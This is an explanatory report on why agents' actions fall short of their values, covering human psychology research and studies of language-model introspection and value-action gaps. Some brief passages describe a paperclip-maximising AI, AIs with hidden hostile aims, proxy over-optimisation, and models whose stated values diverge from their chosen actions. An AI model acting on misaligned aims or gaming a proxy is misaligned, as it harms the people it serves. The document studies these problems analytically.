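# Gaps between what an agent values and what its actions achieve

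## What an agent values, what it tries to do, and what it brings about

People often act against what they care about most. They misjudge what they want, hold false beliefs, overlook the better option, or choose it and then fail to carry it out. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied these failures in humans. AI safety researchers now debate them too, because an AI system could pursue exactly the aim its makers wanted and still do great harm. They disagree about whether to call such a system "aligned".

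Medical advice on infant sleep is a clear human example. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, read 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all of them favoured laying a baby on its back or side. The American author Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and the front in the 1956 edition. In the 1958 edition he argued that a baby on its back is more likely to choke if it vomits, and that it tends to keep its head turned one way, which may flatten the skull on that side. Many writers repeated this, and a good share of the books kept recommending the front until 1988.

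The reasoning was an extrapolation from an untested theory. Front sleeping is a major cause of sudden infant death syndrome. By 1970 two studies had compared babies who died with living babies, and together they put the odds of death about three times as high on the front as on the back, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 7.47 times). Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review of the evidence from 1970 onwards might have prevented over 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 across Europe, the USA and Australasia. Both the people who gave the advice and the parents who followed it were trying to protect infants.

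### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in the general sense, as a being with the capacity to act. The standard philosophical account ties action to intention, but some philosophers think beings that cannot form intentions can also be agents. On that view, simple animals and perhaps machines could be agents.

An agent's values are what it ultimately cares about, whether or not it can state them correctly. A parent who lays a baby on its front to prevent choking values the baby's life, and preventing choking matters only as a means to protecting it. The parent's intention is narrower than this value and more closely tied to the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes three forms of it, and all three apply here: the parent intends in the afternoon to put the baby on its front that night, does so with the intention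 of preventing choking, and does so intentionally. The result is whatever the agent's actions bring about, intended or not. In this case it includes a higher risk of death, which the parent did not intend.

Competence is the knowledge and skill with which an agent pursues an aim, whatever the aim is. In this report, the gap is the difference between the best result an agent could have achieved, judged by its own values, and the result its actions bring about.

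"Alignment" is harder to define. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that alignment is a relation between two things, so a definition has to specify both what should fit and what it should fit to. Researchers differ on both. An AI has intent alignment if it is trying to do what people want it to do, as the researcher Paul Christiano put it on the podcast AXRP (2021), whether or not it succeeds. It has outcome alignment if it brings about what they want. "Friendly" and "unfriendly" are older words for an AI whose effect on people is good or bad, and writers disagree about whether an AI that means well but does harm is unfriendly.

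### Serving one's own values and sharing other people's

How well an agent's actions serve its own values is a separate question from how closely those values match everyone else's, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same. A skilled burglar serves his own values very well, but his victims do not share them. Spock shared the values of the parents who bought his book, but on this one point his advice served those values badly.

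People disagree about a great deal, so this section uses "everyone else" to mean the people an agent's actions affect, and covers only matters on which they broadly agree, such as that infants should live. Both relations come in degrees, but the table below shows only the extreme cases.

| | The agent is effective | The agent is ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Its values match other people's | Benefit: a doctor whose advice keeps infants alive | Well-meant harm: doctors who recommended front sleeping |
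| Its values differ from other people's | The classic danger: an AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense | Often harmless: a burglar who cannot open the lock |

On AXRP, Christiano describes a stereotypical bad case in which an AI wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish. The example is frightening because there is hardly any gap between what the AI values and what its actions achieve.

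A stock example of well-meant harm in the AI literature comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. An AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burning it out and causing a power cut. They class this as a mistake, and reserve "misalignment" for cases in which an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Their distinction depends on what the system knows. It is close to the distinction between the rows of the table but not identical, because an AI with thoroughly alien values could also burn out a transmission line by accident.

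The entry is "often harmless" rather than "harmless" because an ineffective agent can still do damage, as when a clumsy burglar sets fire to the house. An ineffective agent may also become more competent, which would turn well-meant harm into benefit in one row and a harmless agent with bad values into a dangerous one in the other. Jha and colleagues trace a conflict between research programmes to this difference. They separate harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence, and show that a remedy for one can worsen the other. Researchers who worry that language models spread misinformation have reason to welcome work that makes the models invent fewer falsehoods. Researchers who worry about an AI with hidden hostile aims may object to the same work, unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes the system more capable.

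Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that an observer cannot infer misalignment from harm alone, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. He proposes judging an agent as negligence law does, by what was knowable when it acted. Suppose, he writes, that an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and that Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society. Judging by eventual consequences would mean relabeling the system as misaligned decades later, though nothing about it had changed.

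This seems right as a point about evidence, but it does not settle which property "alignment" should refer to. A person who cares mainly about staying alive may reasonably care more about outcomes than about judging machines fairly.

### Why every real agent has a gap

An agent with no gap between what it values and what its actions achieve is an idealisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational action, explains why by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself while he plays. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like him. Emmy is part of the real world she is trying to improve. She is therefore smaller than that world and cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. She is also made of parts that can work against each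 other. If she wants to save the world and assigns part of herself to make money for that purpose, that part may come up with plans that make money but wreck the world.

Humans fall short of Emmy's limits too. The essay *Humans are not automatically strategic* describes people as acting mostly from habit, impulse and convenience. In its account, they recall a goal and pick an action that feels associated with it, but seldom search systematically for the few actions that would serve it best.

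Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its AI model Claude to have, attributes most foreseeable failures of AI systems to harmful values, limited knowledge (of oneself, the world or the situation), or a lack of the wisdom that turns good values and knowledge into good actions. Harmful values put the agent at odds with other people. Limited knowledge and poor judgment widen the gap between what an agent values and what its actions achieve, and can do so even when its values are good.

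### Dividing the gap one flaw at a time

A simple way to measure how much each flaw contributes to a gap is to start from the best possible act, add the agent's flaws one at a time, and note how each changes the result.

Let V(a) be the true expected value of an act a by the agent's real values. Expected value is the sum of each possible result's worth multiplied by its probability. It doesn't depend on which result happens, so a drunk driver who gets home safely still has a gap. "True" means that the probabilities are those supported by the evidence within the agent's reach, even if the agent believes something else.

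In 1944 a New York pathologist named Abramson noticed that two-thirds of infants who died of suffocation lay face down, and a campaign against the front position followed. A year later the paediatrician Woolley rejected the idea. He had covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet. A doctor in 1956 had to choose between these two views, but by 1975 a doctor could see the risk by combining the results of two published studies. Advice to lay babies on their fronts, given with the same good will, therefore came with a wider gap in 1975 than in 1956.

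Now compare five acts:

- a₀ is the best act by the agent's real values.
- a₁ is the act that looks best if the agent mistakes its own values but gets everything else right.
- a₂ is the act that looks best if its beliefs about the world are wrong as well.
- a₃ is the act that looks best, by those same mistaken values and beliefs, among the options the agent actually thought of.
- a₄ is what it finally does.

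The gap is V(a₀) − V(a₄), and it splits into four steps:

V(a₀) − V(a₄) = [V(a₀) − V(a₁)] + [V(a₁) − V(a₂)] + [V(a₂) − V(a₃)] + [V(a₃) − V(a₄)]

The middle terms cancel, so the steps always add up to the whole gap. They measure, in order, what the agent loses through poor self-knowledge, false beliefs, narrow search and weak follow-through.

For example, a woman might value time with her family above all but think she values status most.

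| Flaws so far | What she would do | V | Effect of the new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cut her working hours | 10 | |
| She mistakes her values | Take a promotion | 7 | Loses 3 |
| Her beliefs are also wrong | Found a firm | 2 | Loses 5 |
| She also thinks of too few options | Buy a franchise | 4 | Gains 2 |
| She also follows through badly | Buy the franchise and neglect it | 1 | Loses 3 |

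If she saw herself clearly, she would cut her hours. But she believes she wants status, and if she also knew the facts, she would take the promotion, which is the best route to status and leaves her some evenings. She wrongly believes that founding a firm would bring more status than the promotion, and a new firm would leave her almost no family life. However, she never thinks of founding one. The most promising option she does think of is a franchise, so she buys one and then neglects it. Her gap is 10 − 1 = 9, made up of 3 for mistaking what she wants, 5 for her false belief about founding a firm, −2 for not thinking of founding one, and 3 for neglecting the franchise.

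The minus sign means that her narrow search protected her. It kept her from considering founding a firm, which her false beliefs would have led her to choose. A friend who suggested it would have corrected a real flaw but left her worse off, because even a firm she ran faithfully is worth 2 to her, while a franchise run faithfully is worth 4. Only the self-knowledge step in this sequence can never be negative, since no act is better than the best one. Every later flaw can either help or hurt, as when weak follow-through helps someone whose plan is ruinous.

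When parents were advised to put babies to sleep on their fronts, those who were too careless or too stubborn to do so left their babies safer. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that conscientious parents helped to hide the danger. In studies from before the advice changed, the odds of death were about three times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. In later studies, the odds were about seven times as high. They think low-risk families are the most likely to follow health advice, so while the advice favoured the front, more of the babies who slept that way came from these families, and the position looked less deadly than it was.

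In machine learning, developers often train a system to maximise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Großmann cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that optimising a proxy can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold. He also cites experiments in which Gao and colleagues found that harder optimisation first raised performance by the true standard and then reduced it. If two systems have the same slightly wrong target, the one with the weaker search may do less damage.

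The share of the gap assigned to each flaw also depends on the order in which the flaws are added. Suppose the only other option the woman thought of was to carry on as she is, which is worth 3 by her real values and brings less status than the franchise. If narrow search is added first, while she still has perfect self-knowledge and true beliefs, she picks the franchise as the better of her two options and drops from 10 to 4. Adding her mistaken values and false beliefs changes nothing, because she still ranks the franchise first. Neglect then takes her from 4 to 1. The gap is still 9, but narrow search, which reduced it by 2 in the table, now accounts for 6 of it, while follow-through accounts for 3 and her failure to know herself for none.

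Neither account is mistaken. Averaging each flaw's contribution over all 24 orders in which four flaws can appear gives a single figure per flaw, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Deciding what to fix next requires a different test, which is to change one flaw, leave the others alone, and see what the agent would then do. So a claim that some disaster was "really" a failure of belief or of planning usually has no definite meaning unless it specifies a comparison.

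This arithmetic depends on there being a V, a fact about what the agent really values that its conduct can fall short of. In the story of the woman with the franchise, V was given. With real people, and even more so with AI systems, someone has to work out what V is, and the main evidence is the same flawed conduct that is supposed to be judged against it.

Writers disagree about whether an AI is aligned if it shares people's values but harms them through its own errors. Some call it aligned because of what it was trying to do, while others don't because of what it brought about. A third group says that an agent that fails in this way doesn't have values settled enough to justify either answer. The dispute depends on whether anyone can tell a mistake from a wrong aim, and on whether a well-meaning agent will catch its mistakes before they do great harm.

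## How an agent can be wrong about its own values

The woman who bought a franchise thought she valued status most, but she valued time with her family more. She could also have been wrong about why she acted. She might have taken on extra work last year because she found it hard to refuse her boss, and now remember doing it out of ambition. Or she could have been wrong about how an outcome would feel or matter to her, for instance by expecting a promotion to make her happy for years when the pleasure would fade within weeks.

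Each of these errors can direct sincere effort toward the wrong thing. If she wrongly believes that she values status, she will pursue it, and learning more about the world will only make her better at pursuing it. A mistake about why she did the extra work does no harm at first, because the work is already done, but it does harm once she takes that work as evidence that she is ambitious and applies for the promotion. If she misjudges how the promotion will feel, she may know exactly what she values, such as a contented life, and still choose a poor way to get it. In the previous section's arithmetic, this last mistake counts as a false belief about the world, because her future moods are part of the world.

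In *Miswanting* (2012), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson define wanting as a prediction of liking. On this definition, wanting the wrong thing is the same error as misjudging how it will feel. The definition suits a choice of holiday better than a mother's wish that her children outlive her, because she won't be alive to enjoy that outcome.

Researchers have tested people's errors about their reasons and feelings far more than errors about their values, because they can check what people say about reasons and feelings. An experimenter can find out what influenced a choice and see whether people mention it, or compare how people expected to feel about an event with how they say they feel after it happens. Researchers can't directly check what a person ultimately cares about, so the evidence on values is mostly indirect.

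### The reasons people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, people work out what would plausibly make a person do it and report that. Their reports can still be true, because the real cause is often the obvious one.

Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

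In another test, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. On average, the pairs raised the rate of related answers from 10% to 20%. The pair "ocean–moon", for example, made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. People also blamed a noise that had no detectable effect on their judgements. When the experimenters ran a power saw in the hall during a film, 55% of the viewers who were exposed to the noise said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

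These results concern the causes of people's choices, and people can be unaware of those causes while still knowing what they value. The shoppers wanted the best pair, not the one on the right-hand side of the table, but they had no way to tell four identical pairs apart.

In another of the experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them dislike him. The comparison with the warm version shows instead that disliking him made them find these traits irritating. A student who concluded from her irritation that she couldn't stand foreign accents would have been wrong about her own tastes.

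Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also report that most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and that their predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. This weakens the charge of cherry-picking and fits their theory, since both experimenters and subjects seem to have been guessing from common sense. But with situations chosen this way, the experiments provide little evidence about how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

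The stocking result is also limited because it holds only for the group. Some shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair anyway, so nobody can say that any particular shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked the person to explain the choice.

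Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. Their reasons for "choosing" a face they had rejected were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Some reasons mentioned features that only the rejected face had. A few could only have been about the original choice. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had picked her because she smiled.

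Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010), largely the same group later let people choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, and asked them to taste or smell their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jam changed from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, describes the effect as surviving checks for attention, engagement and social pressure.

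Choice blindness shows that people can fluently and sincerely explain choices they never made, which is a good reason to distrust fluent explanations. It is weaker evidence that people don't know their values. Deciding which of two strangers is prettier has very little consequence, and someone who loses track of that preference may still know which of two jobs she wants.

Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had chosen freely to write them moved toward the position they had defended. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students gave their new opinion as their old one. They may have been right about their current opinion, but they did not notice that it had changed. An agent can likewise describe its current values correctly and not notice that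 they have drifted.

### Evidence that people know what they weigh

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues described Nisbett and Wilson's legacy as mixed, because almost everyone cited their article but no research programme continued it. Attempts to refute the article had also had little success. Peter White had argued that people's reports improve when they remember the events that led to a response, but *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence for this.

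The best recent evidence is much more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues independently estimated the weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices, and compared these estimates with the participants' reports.

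People's reported weights closely matched their estimated weights. The average correlation for each person was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowers the correlations only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. In a survey, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 on average, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

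A person could report her values accurately without introspection, by watching her own choices and inferring what she values. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The people who had made the choices still gave more accurate reports, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films.

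These findings are more consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's than they may seem. The stocking shoppers had no reason to think about position, while the people choosing homes were shown the nine attributes and told at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People seem to know a good deal about the considerations they deliberately weigh and much less about influences they never considered. Attribute weights are also the closest this literature comes to measuring what someone values, at least when choosing a home.

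However, some people in the study did worse than chance, and those who described themselves as more introspective were no more accurate, so feeling that you know yourself is a poor guide to whether you do. It is also much easier to know how much you care about a kitchen than whether you care more about status or family, because choices between status and family are few and years apart, and what you would like to be true affects how you interpret them.

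### How people expect an outcome to feel

Early research on affective forecasting, or predicting one's own future feelings, emphasized people's errors. In *Immune neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues reported six studies in which people overestimated how long they would feel bad after setbacks such as a break-up, a failure to get tenure, an electoral defeat or a rejection by an employer. They proposed that people are unaware of the mental habits that help them recover from bad news. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) add that people overestimate how much they will think about an event. For example, a football fan imagining a victory forgets that he will also have deadlines at work. They note that someone who overestimates the pleasure of a new car might do better to spend the money on something else.

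Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of this error came from how researchers asked the question. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later they report how happy they are in general, with no mention of the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about their feelings when thinking of the event, in which case the prediction and the later report measure different things.

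In one study, 394 students who favoured one of the candidates in the 2008 US presidential election predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. After the election, half of them reported how happy they were in general. These students had made the usual error of overestimating how strongly an event would affect their feelings. Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted, and John McCain's supporters were much less unhappy. The other half reported how happy they were about Obama's victory. In this group, McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings almost exactly, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between prediction and report was 0.30 for the general question and 0.89 for the specific one.

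The 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools both camps, and people need little self-knowledge to foresee that their own side will be happier about winning. The averages within each camp are better evidence, as is a follow-up in which at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the event.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine's team had left out contrary studies, used a faulty classification, merged conditions that were meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. The coding matters most clearly for studies that asked about the event itself straight away. Levine's team found essentially no overestimation in them on average, while Wilson and Gilbert's recoding gave about half a standard deviation. There were seven such studies, and the two sides differed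 sharply on four of them.

*Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the full article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. The average was 3.41 among those who first answered two questions about how well written and absorbing the article was, and 2.93 among those who first watched a neutral two-minute video. The predictions were roughly right while people were still thinking about the child, but too high once their attention had shifted.

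So the original finding holds in a narrower form. People predict fairly well how an event will feel while they are thinking about it, but they overestimate how much it will affect their feelings the rest of the time. A study of the 2020 US election, which Lench, one of Levine's co-authors, discussed in PsyPost's *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results*, again found that voters generally overestimated how strongly they would react.

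Whether this error widens the gap depends on what the person values. If the woman in the example wants a promotion because she expects it to make her happier day to day, she is probably making a mistake. If she wants it because she thinks the work is worth doing, her daily mood matters much less. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their feelings for several days a few months before the September 11, 2001 attacks and again a few months after. Their day-to-day emotions hadn't changed, but when the researchers asked about the attacks, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. Someone who saw only the daily records might conclude that the attacks hadn't mattered to them.

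### Observing one's own mind or inferring it

Peter Carruthers argues that people learn what they believe, want or intend by interpreting their sensory experience, including mental images and the sentences of inner speech, with the same faculty they use to understand others. He grants that they have direct access to the experience itself, but rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that each person has privileged access to her own mind and knows what she wants in a way nobody else can. On his account, people don't notice themselves interpreting, so the conclusion feels like direct knowledge. Much of his evidence comes from cases in which people invent reasons. If they had direct access to their reasons, inventing one should feel different from reporting one.

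Critics can answer that direct access may still be fallible. A conjuror can fool people's eyes, and nobody concludes that they never see anything.

The comparison of deciders with observers doesn't settle the matter, because Carruthers can accept the result. The observers saw only the choices. The deciders may also have pictured the kitchen or muttered to themselves about the traffic, and his theory allows them to use all of that. A decisive test would have to give the observers the deciders' inner speech too, and nobody knows how to do that.

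Eric Schwitzgebel is more sceptical about introspection than most, and thinks people are often wrong even about their current conscious experience. He also regards an attitude as a pattern of acting, feeling and reasoning that a person may fit only in part. For example, a professor might argue sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but be surprised whenever a Black student says something clever. On his account, it is not quite right to say either that she believes what she argues or that she doesn't. If values work the same way, some questions about what a person "really" values have no simple answer that the person could get wrong.

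Richard Moran objects to treating self-knowledge as a search for evidence. A woman who asks herself whether status matters more than her family is usually thinking about status and her family, not inspecting her own mind. Her answer is partly a decision, so if she then behaves otherwise, she may have failed to live up to it rather than been wrong about her values.

If Carruthers is right, the woman should keep a diary and ask a candid friend, because she was already relying on that kind of outside evidence. On Moran's view, she may learn from a diary that she isn't doing what she decided, but she still has to make the decision herself.

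### What language models report about themselves

Researchers can ask language models similar questions. They can also run experiments on a model that they could never run on a person, such as planting a habit or a thought and then testing whether the model can report it.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as taking risky gambles or writing insecure computer code, but did not describe it. When they asked the models about themselves, the gambling models described themselves as inclined to take risks, and the coding models described their code as insecure. These descriptions were true, and the models could not have copied them from the examples.

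This is more than consistent talk, but it doesn't show that the models examined themselves. Training might have strengthened a general notion of boldness that shaped both the gambles and the self-description, without either causing the other.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues used a design much like the one with deciders and observers. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, and when the researchers changed its behaviour, its predictions changed too. This suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the second lacked. The researchers left the limits of this ability in more complex scenarios to future work.

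Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for self-observation more directly. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey took the activation pattern for a concept, such as "all caps", added it while the model was working on something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Sometimes the model immediately reported one and named the concept correctly. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

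The common-cause explanation is less convincing here. An injected pattern for "all caps" might well make a model talk about capital letters, but it has no obvious connection to the idea that a thought was injected. Lindsey suspects that other details in the models' reports, such as one model's description of the thought as "overly intense", are embellishments that the wording of the prompt encouraged.

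Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download, with mixed implications:

- Vogel reproduced the detection result in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports. Godet found better-than-chance detection on a task without a yes-or-no answer, so the result isn't just a push toward saying "yes".
- Rivera and Africa used a small amount of extra training to raise detection to as much as 95.5%, and correct naming to 71.2%, on concepts the model had not met in that training.
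- *Latent Introspection* (2026) looked at the scores a model gives to possible next words. The scores carried a signal of the injection even when the model's answer denied it.
- The same paper cites work in which models could not reliably tell an injected thought from a matching change to the text they were reading.

The last result is the strongest reason to doubt that this is introspection, because it suggests that the models detect something odd without knowing whether it lies in themselves or in the text. *Latent Introspection* also mentions experiments from 2023 in which models invented explanations for answers that a biasing feature had produced, much as the stocking shoppers did. And noticing a planted thought about capital letters is very different from knowing what one values.

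*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen et al., 2025) compares the values that models state with the actions they choose across a range of cultural and social scenarios. The rate of agreement was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5-turbo and reached 0.653 for the best model, GPT-4o-mini. Shen and colleagues call these gaps alarming but say that firm conclusions need further validation. Both models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The method also compares only model outputs, so it can show whether a model's statements and choices agree but provides no separate evidence of what the model values.

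### When words and deeds differ

Suppose a manager says that her family comes first, and then works every weekend. She may be wrong about what she values. She may be saying what her colleagues like to hear. She may value both her family and her firm, and find that the firm needs her more this year. Or she may have meant it in January, and changed her priorities after the firm lost its largest customer in March. What she said and how she spends her weekends fit all four explanations, so we can't tell from these alone which is true.

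One way to narrow down the possible explanations is to offer her a private bet on how many weekends she will work next quarter. If she wins, she knew what she was going to do, so her trouble is probably not ignorance of her own priorities. If she loses, it helps to know whether anything changed in the meantime. If her values conflict, she is likely to work consistently fewer weekends when the firm needs her less or her children need her more. If she is repeating what people like to hear, she is likely to say something different to an audience that admires long hours.

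The same alternatives apply to the models that Shen and colleagues tested. Their training may have rewarded them for endorsing widely admired values, regardless of what they then choose. Calling this insincere may be too strong, since it needn't involve any intention to mislead. An action that serves one value often works against another, so a model that endorses both loyalty and honesty must sometimes act against one of them. For a language model, even rewording the question can be a change of circumstances.

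Asking the model to predict its choice beforehand would be a useful addition. Binder and colleagues have shown that models can learn to make such predictions. If a model says it values honesty but correctly predicts that it will pick the dishonest option, its actions don't match its stated values, but it knows how it will behave. If it predicts that it will be honest and then picks the dishonest option, the case for poor self-knowledge is much stronger.

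It is just as unsafe to conclude that an agent knows its own values because its actions match what it says. The woman with the franchise said she wanted status and pursued it. She would score high on a test that compared her statements with her choices, even though she was wrong about what she valued most.

An agent can correctly predict its own actions and still fail to act on its values. A smoker may say that she wants to quit, bet a friend that she will still be smoking in March, and win. She knows what she wants and what she will do, so she would need help with something other than self-knowledge.

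## How poor planning and weak follow-through defeat good intentions

An agent that knows exactly what it values still needs to make a good plan and carry it out. Planning means finding possible courses of action and comparing them by their expected results. Follow-through means doing what one has chosen. The smoker who bet that she would still be smoking in March may have a sensible plan for quitting, but her follow-through is poor.

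Good intentions can fail at several points. The agent may never think of the best option. If it does, it may overlook a side effect or misjudge how long and hard the work will be. Even a sound plan achieves little if the agent abandons it.

### Options never considered and side effects missed

Researchers have trouble studying the options people never think of, because asking about an option brings it to mind. Language models are easier to test in one respect, since an experimenter can give them a fixed set of options and count how many they try.

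In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma2, a family of Google models. Each model faced a row of buttons that gave rewards, which varied randomly around a different average for each button, and had 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried 6.5 of them on average, and the smallest tried four. The models settled early on the best button they had found and rarely tried a new one after the tenth press.

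The simplest remedy, having the models try every button at the start, worked best. With it, the largest model came close to the results of a standard algorithm that the paper treats as optimal. So the model could compare the options well enough once it had information about all of them, and it had been doing poorly mainly because it hadn't tried them all.

Stopping a search early can be reasonable when there are too many options to try, as when someone looks for a flat in a city. Schmied and colleagues accept that 50 presses are too few for a test with 20 buttons, where even the larger models tried only 45% of them. But with ten buttons, trying each one once leaves 40 presses to use on the best one.

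An agent may miss a side effect because it has a false belief or because it plans badly. The power-grid AI in the Google DeepMind example overloaded a transmission line because it didn't know that the line needed maintenance. If it had held the maintenance records but never checked them before rerouting the power, its beliefs would have been true and it would still have burned out the line. Similarly, a couple who move to the country for the quiet may know how far away their offices are, yet compare gardens for months and never add up the hours they will spend driving.

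### Misjudging time and difficulty

In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open early in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross cite this case but note that promoters of large public projects may quote low figures on purpose to win approval. They looked for the same error in students, who had less to gain from misleading anyone.

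Thirty-seven psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis predicted when they would hand it in. On average, they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their prediction. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by that date.

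Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named this error the planning fallacy. A person who commits it is confident that her own project will go to plan, even though she knows that most similar projects have run late. The error affects ordinary tasks as well as theses. In a second study, students predicted when they would finish tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, and took nearly twice as long as they expected. On average, they were 70% to 74% sure of finishing by the time they predicted, but did so only about 40% of the time. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so they probably weren't just trying to make a good impression.

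A third study suggests why this happens. Students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71% of their remarks described how they would do the work, 7% were about how similar work had gone before, and only 3% were about what might go wrong. When the researchers asked them why they had finished earlier work late, they tended to blame circumstances that might not happen again.

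Remembering the past may not be enough. In that study, the students who finished on time hadn't mentioned past experiences significantly more often than those who finished late. But when researchers in a further experiment told students to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions, the optimistic bias disappeared. Outside observers used past experience more readily, but they overestimated how long other people would take.

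How much harm the error does depends on what else the person has planned around the estimate. In the study of everyday tasks, the students with a deadline expected to finish about a week early. They finished about two days early on average, and four in five met the deadline, so misjudging the time did most of them little harm. The same error would do more harm to a student who accepts a full-time job in May because she expects to finish her thesis in April. Optimism can even help. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), a review of why people don't do what they intend, cites research by Zhang and Fishbach in which people put more effort into optimistic goals than into realistic ones, and did better as a result.

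### From intention to action

People's intentions predict what they do fairly well. Sheeran and Webb report an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies. But correlations can overstate the effect of intentions, since someone who already runs every morning will say she intends to run. A better test is to strengthen the intentions of randomly chosen people and see how much their behaviour changes.

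Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments on changing intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the typical treated person ranked above about 75% of untreated people in intention but only about 64% in behaviour. Some of the change in behaviour may not have come from stronger intentions, because a programme that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how. McDermott (2016) cites a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau as contrary evidence.

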